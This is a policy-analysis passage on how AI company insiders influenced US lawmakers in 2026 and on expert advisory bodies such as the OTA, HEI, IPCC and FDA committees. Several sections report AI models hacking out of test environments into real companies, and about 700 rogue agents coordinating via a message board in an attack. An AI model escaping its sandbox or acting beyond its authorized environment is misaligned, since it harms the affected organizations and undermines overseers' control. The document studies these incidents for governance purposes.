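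This doesn't make the signatories insincere, but it makes their signatures weaker evidence. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive and probably risked little. As with Krishna and Morgan's like-minded experts, having signatories from rival companies adds less than it seems to, because rivals may well lean the same way on a slowdown that would bind them all. Comments that go beyond the company's position are more independent evidence. In its endorsement, OpenAI said only that the world might need to pace AI at some point, whereas Leo Gao, one of its researchers, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

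The companies also had an interest in more predictable rules. Nolan reports that in the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had restricted the release of several models with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. A company in that position might prefer an agreed international system even if nobody there feared a catastrophe. But the companies' motives matter less for a request to develop tools than for a request to ban something, because officials could later decide not to use the tools.

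Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, endorsed the statement a week after its publication and called for mandatory rules, which the signatories had not requested. He also mentioned the recent break-ins, so the statement may not have been what persuaded him.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the statement as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later. He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and his job was to improve models rather than study their dangers. Hajdari (2026), in *'A gamble with our lives'*, dates his departure to 8 September 2026. In a thread on X, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives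 had the same fears in private but chose their public words to sound sensible.

Coxon was mainly telling the public what his colleagues believed. They could confirm or deny this, though no test of a model could, and two of them did so while still working at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports both replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one.

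Hubinger's version is more exact than Coxon's because he gave a probability, said it was his own estimate and allowed ten years. Coxon gave no probability and spoke of the end of the decade, which is only about four years away. A senator who heard only Coxon might conclude that insiders expect a catastrophe by 2030, whereas someone who puts the chance a little above 10 per cent thinks it probably won't happen even by 2036. Both views can justify urgent action, but they describe different levels of risk.

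The second colleague, Samuel Marks, leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that more senior employees were more concerned. He also pointed to recent cases, which outsiders could check, of models from several developers hacking their way out of tests and into real companies. These cases are better evidence of danger than the strength of anyone's belief. Estimates like Hubinger's are not unique to Anthropic. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

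Financial interests don't easily explain these statements. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so employees who wanted a high share price seemingly had a reason to keep quiet about extinction. But according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reported that both companies had treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders. If so, Hubinger and Marks may have risked little by agreeing with him. Employees of a less tolerant company would have to rely on whatever legal protection they had. An official would want to know whether Coxon still owned shares in either of his former employers.

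Politicians responded within days. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the warnings had jolted some lawmakers. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill that might appear the following week. Klobuchar said it was clear that Congress should act now. Representative Ro Khanna published a five-step plan that included certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing by experts.

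Coxon's resignation probably made lawmakers readier to act, but mostly on plans they already had. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune had started on their bill before he resigned, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before he left. Cruz said the three senators' bill would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, whereas Coxon had warned about companies racing towards AI that improves itself.

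Gold also mentions that frontier developers and public advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff feedback on the senators' unpublished draft. The companies' comments on the bill's wording may well have had more effect on it than Coxon's public thread, but they were private, so the public couldn't read or dispute them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote the same week that the window for AI policy was open for now, and that "we intend to use it".

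### Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony

Daniel Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. He resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. He now runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. On 30 September 2026 he testified to a Senate subcommittee about the break-in at Hugging Face. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, warned that companies were racing to automate AI research, and guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance they would succeed by the end of 2028. People would then depend on explanations written by AI systems to know what other AI systems were doing.

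He recommended much more transparency. He said there had been several rogue groups of agents, but that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been allowed to investigate only one incident and had only six days on OpenAI's premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research, citing recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of theirs for AI research and development. He gave 10 per cent as an example of a lower share, which would free computing power for safety research and for customers.

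Kokotajlo was an open issue advocate who said why he had left the company he was criticizing and clearly labelled his forecast as a guess. His testimony was limited because he no longer saw OpenAI's internal records and relied on estimates, other people's investigations and a published statement by a current OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam. Other witnesses filled some of the gaps. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that about 1,200 of roughly 10,000 agents had joined a shared message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation to appear, so nobody could give OpenAI's side.

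Kokotajlo also proposed a way to tell whether the companies' calls for a slowdown were a cover for regulatory capture. He argued that if they really slowed down, the trend in their progress towards automating AI research would bend downwards. This is a good test of whether the companies mean what they say, provided that an outsider measures the trend. It is a poorer test of capture, because a rule that slowed every company and kept out new competitors would also bend the trend downwards, and might suit the leading companies well.

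Not all the senators took up his recommendations. Hawley was interested in making companies liable for damage their systems cause. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that a slowdown would help China, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts its own internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. China was the only question that divided them so openly, and as a former OpenAI forecaster he knew little more about it than they did.

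### Congressional fellows with funders tied to AI companies

A person can also advise from inside a legislator's office. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that AI companies should need a licence, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

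The funder had several ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would push for licensing requirements that only the largest companies could meet. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, mainly wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

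Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, called the suggestion of financial motives misguided. He argued that the rules would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than start-ups, because they covered only the most advanced models. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

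Politico found some evidence against the denial about selection. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also mentioned valuing ideological diversity. But the financial theory has a weakness too, because Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, saying it looked like picking winners. Shared beliefs explain the pattern better than profit does, though they can also create a conflict of interest.

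Politico did not show that any fellow had changed a bill. Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow had worked on his licensing plan, and other offices said that senior staff supervised theirs. Critics and supporters agreed that Congress lacked staff who understood the technology. Barring the fellows would remove a conflict of interest, but it would probably leave offices more dependent on company lobbyists for information. The disclosure Skaggs demanded had fewer drawbacks, but it would help only if the people reading a draft bill knew who had paid the person who wrote it.

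### When the company itself answers

Representative Greg Casar (2026) was not satisfied with Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken out of test environments. He asked the company about three incidents in August, and on 2 September he wrote to Amodei that the reply was insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs or said how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorized environment. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but Casar could not tell from the reply which models or period they covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones.

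Anthropic had also assured him that the safeguards on its released products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar said nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this assurance while the company withheld the logs. The assurance might be correct, but Anthropic could have given it just as easily if it were false.

The timeline in his letter makes the original disclosure look less voluntary. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and might have taken much longer to look without that disclosure.

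Anthropic may have had legitimate reasons for withholding the logs, which could help others repeat a break-in or expose weaknesses in the organizations the models had entered. Casar accepted that Anthropic had promised to work with METR on an independent review, and outside reviewers could see material that would be unsafe to publish. He also pointed out that OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident on 26 August, so a company can evidently offer more than assurances. Casar was hardly neutral, since he and Sanders unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence the next day, but an impartial official would have had the same reasons to ask for the logs.

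The same problem arises when companies ask for regulation. In September, after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for rules and independent testing, the Associated Press asked what they stood to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the leading companies were using safety to look like the best bet for investors and so shut out smaller competitors. He called this "a wall or a moat" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled*, 2026). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction pushed aside present dangers such as the military use of AI.

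The companies replied that their actions matched their words. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training its most advanced models. A company gives something up when it pauses training, so a pause is more persuasive than a speech. Rolfes described a motive involving investors, which would not make a law a bad one. Shoker's point is stronger because it concerns what officials get to discuss, which Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned more often than any other channel of influence. But the two kinds of danger are less separate than Shoker suggests, since Marks and Kokotajlo both based their warnings about the future partly on this year's break-ins.

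Karpf (2026), a critic who favours regulation, agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked why someone in Amodei's position should decide how fast everyone goes.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's case for rules starts from competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that commercial incentives could drive companies into a race to the bottom, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added that the size of the risk depended on how developers built AI and how societies governed it.

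He proposed principles for a law, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists under five headings:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI.
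- The last principle was pacing the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios column. That column, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), described pleas for strict limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made on the same day.

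Sacks, who still advised President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. In September he argued that product liability should discipline AI companies and that their models should not need government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said companies that thought their own models dangerous could slow down without asking for anything in return. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

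In October, Sacks complained that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and that it counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if applied only to true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

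His point about the threshold is good. Computing power gets cheaper, so in a few years many more companies will be able to afford a fixed number of operations that only a few can afford today. Audits and risk assessments cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they would be a heavier burden for a start-up than for Anthropic. Viscusi made a similar argument about the cotton dust rules.

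The wait of 60 to 90 days, by contrast, would bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would hurt them most when they were ahead. But a wait that applied equally to everyone might preserve the companies' ranking, which would benefit the leader. The same law could therefore include both a clause that serves the public and one that serves Anthropic.

The argument for liability is harder to assess. If a company has to pay for the damage its models cause, it has a reason to be careful, and the government doesn't need inspectors to decide what is safe. But liability takes effect after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe like the one Hubinger described. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" also said that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone. Coxon rejected that excuse when Anthropic's staff used it to justify staying in the race.

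Sacks also has an interest in the outcome, since he is a venture capitalist and investors in start-ups have reason to dislike rules that apply to start-ups. That doesn't refute his argument about the threshold, just as Anthropic's lead doesn't refute Amodei's argument about competition. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the charge of capture was still only a prediction, because there was no law yet to compare with the public interest. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that at the start of December Amodei was again asking Congress to act, and that his ideas had been received coldly outside Anthropic.

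Curi (2026) had already reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. If officials stop listening to chief executives, they may turn to the companies' researchers instead, or discount the researchers too. A researcher could help in the dispute over the threshold without taking either man's side, by estimating how many companies would train a model above 10²⁵ operations this year and how many would in three years.

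## Institutions built between scientists and politicians

If an Anthropic researcher estimated how many companies would soon train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, Sacks would have a reason to doubt the figure. Amodei would have a similar reason to doubt an estimate from a venture capital firm. An organization that both men trusted could give them a shared estimate, even if they still disagreed about the law. Governments have set up such organizations for air pollution, medicines, the ozone layer and the climate, and each gives industry experts a different job.

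### Guston's theory

David Guston, a political scientist then at Rutgers University, called these institutions boundary organizations because they work on the border between science and politics. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets out three criteria. A boundary organization gives people on both sides the chance, and sometimes a reason, to make things both can use. It involves scientists, officials and professionals who mediate between them. It also answers separately to each side.

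Scholars of science use the term "boundary object" for something that both sides can use for their own purposes. Computer models of crops and groundwater on the High Plains of the United States are an example. Farmers there are draining the aquifer that waters their crops, and county educators, who work for the state agricultural college, help farmers and scientists build the models together. Farmers know their land and scientists know the hydrology, so neither group alone could make a model that the other would trust. An elected county committee helps set each educator's priorities and can recommend that the college hire or fire them. Educators therefore answer to the committee if they neglect the farmers and to the college if they get the science wrong.

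The idea of answering to two sides comes from economic theories of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who may hide information. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress is the only principal watching the agency, and a firm can tempt the agency to conceal what it finds. A boundary organization has two principals, and either can withdraw its money or cooperation if the organization favors the other. Guston thought that accountability to opposing authorities would keep an organization stable, whereas people who want to protect science from politics usually try to isolate scientists from pressure.

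The theory has weak points. Guston and colleagues described their workshop as a plausibility check, not a formal test, and they studied organizations that already looked like good candidates. They also judged success by whether both principals were satisfied, but an agency and an industry could both be satisfied with a weak rule and a body that never questioned it. Members of the public would have no say except through the agency.

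Boundary organizations also struggle when people disagree about values. Two sides can share a groundwater model because both want to know how fast the water is falling. They have no comparable question to share in Pielke's example of a community deciding whether to permit abortion. An organization that answered to both sides would have to avoid the main issue or recommend something that one side rejected. Britain's Warnock Commission did calm the dispute over embryo research, but by proposing a political compromise. A boundary organization could estimate how much a slowdown in AI would cost, but it could not settle whether the extra safety was worth that cost.

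Sometimes people argue about facts because it is easier than admitting they disagree about values. Another study won't end that kind of dispute, because the losing side can always find a new flaw in the evidence.

### Five designs

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress from 1972 to 1995. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies air pollution with money from industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Expert panels advise the countries that signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. Committees advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs and other products.

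| | OTA | HEI | Montreal technical panels | IPCC | FDA committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Congress | EPA and industry | Governments, and employers for many members' time | Governments, and employers for authors' time | FDA |
| Who appoints | Leaders of Congress chose the board | Sponsors approve the board, which chooses the committees | Governments nominate experts and appoint the panel's leaders | An elected bureau picks authors from nominations | FDA |
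| Who drafts | Staff | Scientists under contract, then a review committee | Committees of experts | Volunteer scientists | FDA staff and the product's maker, before the meeting |
| Who votes | The board, on which studies to do and release | The board, on which scientists to fund | Nobody, because experts seek consensus and record dissent | Nobody, because governments approve summaries by consensus | Scientists and most consumer and patient members |
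| Who can stop publication | The board | Not the sponsors | No single government | Governments, for sentences in a summary | FDA can decline to hold a meeting |
| What industry experts may do | Advise on a study | Suggest topics and review some drafts | Join and lead committees | Write chapters, if they pass a conflict check | Present evidence, or sit without a vote |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

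Committee chairs in Congress usually requested the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) studies, and a board of six Republicans and six Democrats approved them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. According to the Center for Study of Responsive Law, a chair could also make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member, so the minority party had some access. OTA's staff wrote the reports with advice from outside panels, which could include company experts but had no veto.

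OTA's reports described risks and benefits without telling lawmakers what to do. According to an article on the history site Bunk, members on opposite sides of an issue could cite the same report. This role is very close to Pielke's "honest broker", and Guston argued that OTA's structure produced it. Scholars had wondered why OTA did not become partisan over time, as other policy analysis bodies had. An analyst who recommended a ban might have pleased half the board and angered the other half, so offering options was safer.

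Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and closed OTA the following year. Guston and colleagues attribute the closure mainly to the new majority's wish to cut spending. But OTA had a budget of only $22 million and about 200 staff. Some Republicans also resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plan, and members of both parties complained that its studies took too long.

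OTA's closure exposes a gap in Guston's explanation. The two parties had equal numbers on OTA's board, but Congress sets budgets by majority vote, so accountability to both parties protected OTA only while each had enough power to defend it. OTA's reports never took a side, which may also have left it with few members of Congress willing to defend it.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. It has instead expanded technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) counts 16 such assessments at GAO from 2002 to 2019. In 2019, GAO set up a dedicated office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. The Belfer Center (2026) at Harvard still sees a widening gap between the complexity of science and Congress's ability to use it, and proposes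 a new body inside Congress, the Congressional Futures Office. Without analysts of their own, legislators depend more on whichever outside experts offer to help, and AI companies can afford to send many.

### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, the EPA and the car industry were fighting over emissions standards and the science behind them. In 1977 Congress required carmakers to prove that their products did not threaten public health, but the EPA did not trust the industry's research. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded each side to give about $3 million to an independent institute, the Health Effects Institute (HEI). Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, was the first chair of its board.

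HEI asks its sponsors what they need to know, but its own committee chooses the scientists. A separate committee reviews the finished work and publishes its criticisms alongside the scientists' report. Sponsors approve appointments to the board but have no control over it afterwards. At the Council for Tobacco Research, by contrast, the companies' lawyers had the final say on special projects.

HEI's best-known work concerned two studies linking fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a difference of 17 per cent. In 1997 the EPA used both to justify new air quality standards. Industry and members of Congress attacked the studies, and some demanded that the researchers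 publish their data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organize an independent reanalysis, and agreed to open their data to a team that HEI would choose by competition. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. The team put the relative risk of death at 1.28 in the Six Cities data, compared with the original 1.26, and at 1.18 in the Cancer Society data, compared with 1.17.

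The team then tested whether the findings would disappear under different assumptions. Most changes, such as adding physical activity or marital status, made little difference. But the link with fine particles weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities or for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, and it was stronger among people who had not finished high school. In the Six Cities data, the link fell substantially, though it remained statistically significant, when the team accounted for the decline in pollution over time. The reanalysis therefore supported some of the critics' points while confirming the main finding. The original researchers commented on the work in the same volume, and neither the EPA nor the companies reviewed its contents before publication.

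This did not end the political fight, because people who objected to the cost of the standards still had a reason to attack the evidence. In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind the two studies. In January 2021 the EPA finished a rule that would have given less weight to studies with unpublished data, but a court threw out the rule within weeks.

The method would suit an AI company's records. If publishing its test logs would help attackers, a developer could instead open them to a team that someone else selects. Like HEI's team, these outsiders could check whether the developer's summary matches its logs and whether the conclusion survives different assumptions. But Harvard and the American Cancer Society had reason to cooperate because they expected the reanalysis to support them. A developer with embarrassing logs would have less reason to volunteer.

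HEI's independence has had drawbacks. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness, a trade-off Cash and colleagues later described. Joint funding can also become unbalanced. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* shows that EPA grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's total contribution rose because its payments for separate energy research increased from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. But its support for the original programme now looks less secure, and if that support disappeared, industry would be the main sponsor of the research on vehicle pollution.

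Industry scientists also have a modest role in HEI's reviews. Its 2025 peer reviewers for energy research include people from ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, along with many more from universities and government. Reviewers can point out errors but do not choose the conclusions.

### The Montreal Protocol's technical panels

The Montreal Protocol gives industry experts a much larger role. Governments must review its controls at least every four years using expert assessments. Its technology and economics panel has committees of engineers who judge whether users can replace each chemical and how soon. Many work for companies that make or use the chemicals. They serve as individuals and do not represent their employers, though their employers often pay for their time.

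Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had dozens of uses, including refrigerating food, making foam and cleaning electronic circuit boards. Few officials knew whether a factory could do without them, but the engineers did, and they often found that it could stop using them sooner than governments had expected. The committee on halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, pointed out that much of the halon escaping into the air came from tests, training and leaks, not from fighting fires. Users could stop most of those releases and recycle existing stocks. In 1992 governments agreed to end production of halons in developed countries by 1994, two years before the deadline for CFCs.

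It helped that governments had already decided to cut the chemicals, so the committees did not have to debate whether the ozone layer was worth protecting. A company facing a deadline gained more from learning how to meet it than from insisting that nobody could. Edward Parson stressed these private benefits in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). Engineers who took part learned what other firms had tried and worked on problems they found interesting.

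Commercial interests also differed. Telephone equipment makers such as Northern Telecom in Canada and AT&T in the United States bought CFCs to clean circuit boards but did not sell them. Both looked for alternatives and shared what they learned with competitors, since they did not compete on cleaning. Some manufacturers saved money by soldering in a way that left nothing to clean. Chemical companies such as DuPont hoped to sell the replacements. If one engineer claimed that no substitute existed, another in the same room might already have used one. Krishna and Morgan's model requires this combination of opposing interests and equal knowledge.

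The arrangement worked less well when the users who depended on a chemical and the companies that sold it both wanted to delay its removal. This happened with methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill soil pests before planting crops such as strawberries. The committee on methyl bromide had much more trouble agreeing on what was feasible. Developed countries were due to stop ordinary use in 2005, but the United States and others obtained large exemptions for years afterwards.

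Industry engineers may also have favoured solutions that their industries could sell. Chemical companies promoted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the early 1990s Greenpeace helped an East German manufacturer develop a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons instead. Much of the industry had dismissed this technology as a fire risk, but it later spread around the world. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut HFCs as well. The committees did assess hydrocarbons, so one cannot blame them entirely for the use of HFCs, but engineers tend to know most about the technologies their employers have invested in.

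### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Governments have more control over the wording of IPCC reports than over the Montreal panels' reports. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. Government delegates then go through the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the lead scientists present, and must reach consensus on it. They can soften or delete a sentence, but the summary must stay consistent with the chapters.

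In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report. They removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared that rivals would use the figures in climate negotiations. The material stayed in the report's chapters, which far fewer officials read. Supporters of line-by-line approval say that governments find it harder to reject a text they have agreed to. But two months after governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference formally "welcome" the report.

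Until 2011 the IPCC had no policy on conflicts of interest. The InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies, recommended one in a 2010 review, after the IPCC had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 and critics had questioned its chair's links to companies. The policy now requires the IPCC's leaders, authors and review editors to declare their interests. It defines a conflict as an interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organization an unfair advantage.

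Holding a strong view is not a conflict under the policy if the person doesn't stand to gain from it. The IPCC also keeps the declarations confidential, so readers can't see what a chapter's authors declared. Oil company employees have worked on IPCC reports before and after the change. Environmental groups objected, but an oil company scientist who writes part of a chapter has to satisfy university co-authors and answer thousands of comments from outside reviewers.

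### FDA advisory committees

Many FDA committees include an industry member who cannot vote. According to MedTech Dive, this member is supposed to represent the industry as a whole rather than their employer. The company whose product is under review presents its evidence separately.

On 17 April 2025, the FDA announced that it would limit company employees' membership on its advisory committees (Govind, 2025, *FDA to Limit Industry Employees From Its Advisory Committees*). Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, called their presence a "cozy relationship" that concerned many Americans. Company employees could still attend and present their views, and could still be members where the law required it or in rare cases where only a company employee had the expertise.

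In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, Genevieve Kanter, who published the 2014 study of FDA votes as Pham-Kanter, expected a ban on industry members of FDA advisory committees to change little. Industry members could not vote, and a 1997 law appeared to require them on newer committees. She said the industry ties of the scientists who did vote were the harder problem. She thought industry members could usefully raise practical constraints such as manufacturing, which the product's maker generally cannot mention unless a committee member asks.

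Makary wanted to give more weight to patients and carers, but they can have ties as well. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (Millman, 2026) describes Kanter's newer study of nearly 240 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At nearly 40 per cent of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative had an active tie to an advocacy group that drugmakers funded. At 11 per cent, the group had received money from the maker of the product under review. Members often did not disclose these ties. The study did not show that the ties changed any votes, but a rule that covers only employees would miss all of these ties.

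The limits on employees did not keep out promoters either. In July 2026 an FDA panel considered peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported the panel's membership in advance, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. The panel narrowly backed broader use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). Employment rules do not prevent whoever appoints a committee from choosing members who already hold the desired view.

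### The lawsuit over ties to the opposing side

Congress wrote a stricter rule for the FDA's tobacco committee. Voting members may not have received money from a tobacco company in the 18 months before they join. The law does not similarly limit money from companies that gain when people stop smoking.

In 2011 the cigarette makers Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds sued the FDA over the membership of its Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee. Three members had consulted for companies developing nicotine replacement products and had testified against tobacco companies in court. That year the committee had concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. In July 2014 Judge Richard Leon ruled for the companies. *Court Finds Three Appointments Tainted the FDA's Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee* (Cormier and Clissold, 2014) reports that he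 rejected the FDA's claim that the consulting work created no conflict. He ordered the FDA to appoint a new committee and barred it from using the menthol report.

An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2016 because the harms the companies feared were too remote and uncertain to give them the right to sue, according to Justia's summary of *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2016). No higher court has therefore decided whether the three members should have served.

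Leon had a good point about the consulting, because a company that sells nicotine patches would probably gain from a menthol ban. His objection to the members' testimony is broader, because experts who have studied smoking for decades will usually have concluded that it kills, and courts will ask them to say so. Under the IPCC's distinction, the fees from repeated testimony are a financial interest but the opinion is not. In AI, someone who sells safety tests would have a conflict of interest over a law that requires them, but scientists would not be disqualified just for saying publicly that AI is dangerous.

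### Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect their health policies on tobacco from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines based on the principle that the industry's interests conflict fundamentally and irreconcilably with public health. Under these guidelines, officials should meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, hold those meetings openly, and refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and the industry's help in drafting laws.

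Article 5.3 still allows governments to collect information from tobacco companies, and its guidelines recommend requiring the companies to report on their production, marketing spending and lobbying. A company can therefore have a duty to supply facts without taking part in decisions about how to use them. Governments apply these rules unevenly. In China, the same state organization runs the tobacco monopoly and helps to regulate it.

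### When to exclude industry and when to include it

Tobacco companies and CFC makers both sold harmful products, but the treaties treat them in opposite ways. A chemical company could stop making CFCs and sell something else to the same customers, whereas a cigarette company loses money whenever a health policy gets its customers to quit. Tobacco companies had also deceived officials, and epidemiologists did not need their help, so governments lost little by limiting contact with them.

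Including industry is more promising when governments have settled the goal, the participating companies have different interests, and participants can check each other's claims. For example, an engineer who says a new solvent will clean a circuit board can provide a sample. Excluding industry makes more sense when it would lose from any effective policy, or when outsiders can get the evidence elsewhere. Officials should also be able to change their approach, because the Montreal Protocol's design worked for solvents but ran into problems with methyl bromide.

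AI companies fit neither pattern. They sell useful products and could in principle sell safer ones, as the chemical companies did. But a limit on how capable models may become would reduce what they hope to sell, and the companies are currently the only source of much of the evidence. The best arrangement therefore depends on the question. Company researchers should help work out how an outside tester can examine a model without leaking it, which resembles the engineers' question about solvents. But every frontier developer has a stake in whether companies may build much more capable models at all, so their employees should not have a vote on that question.

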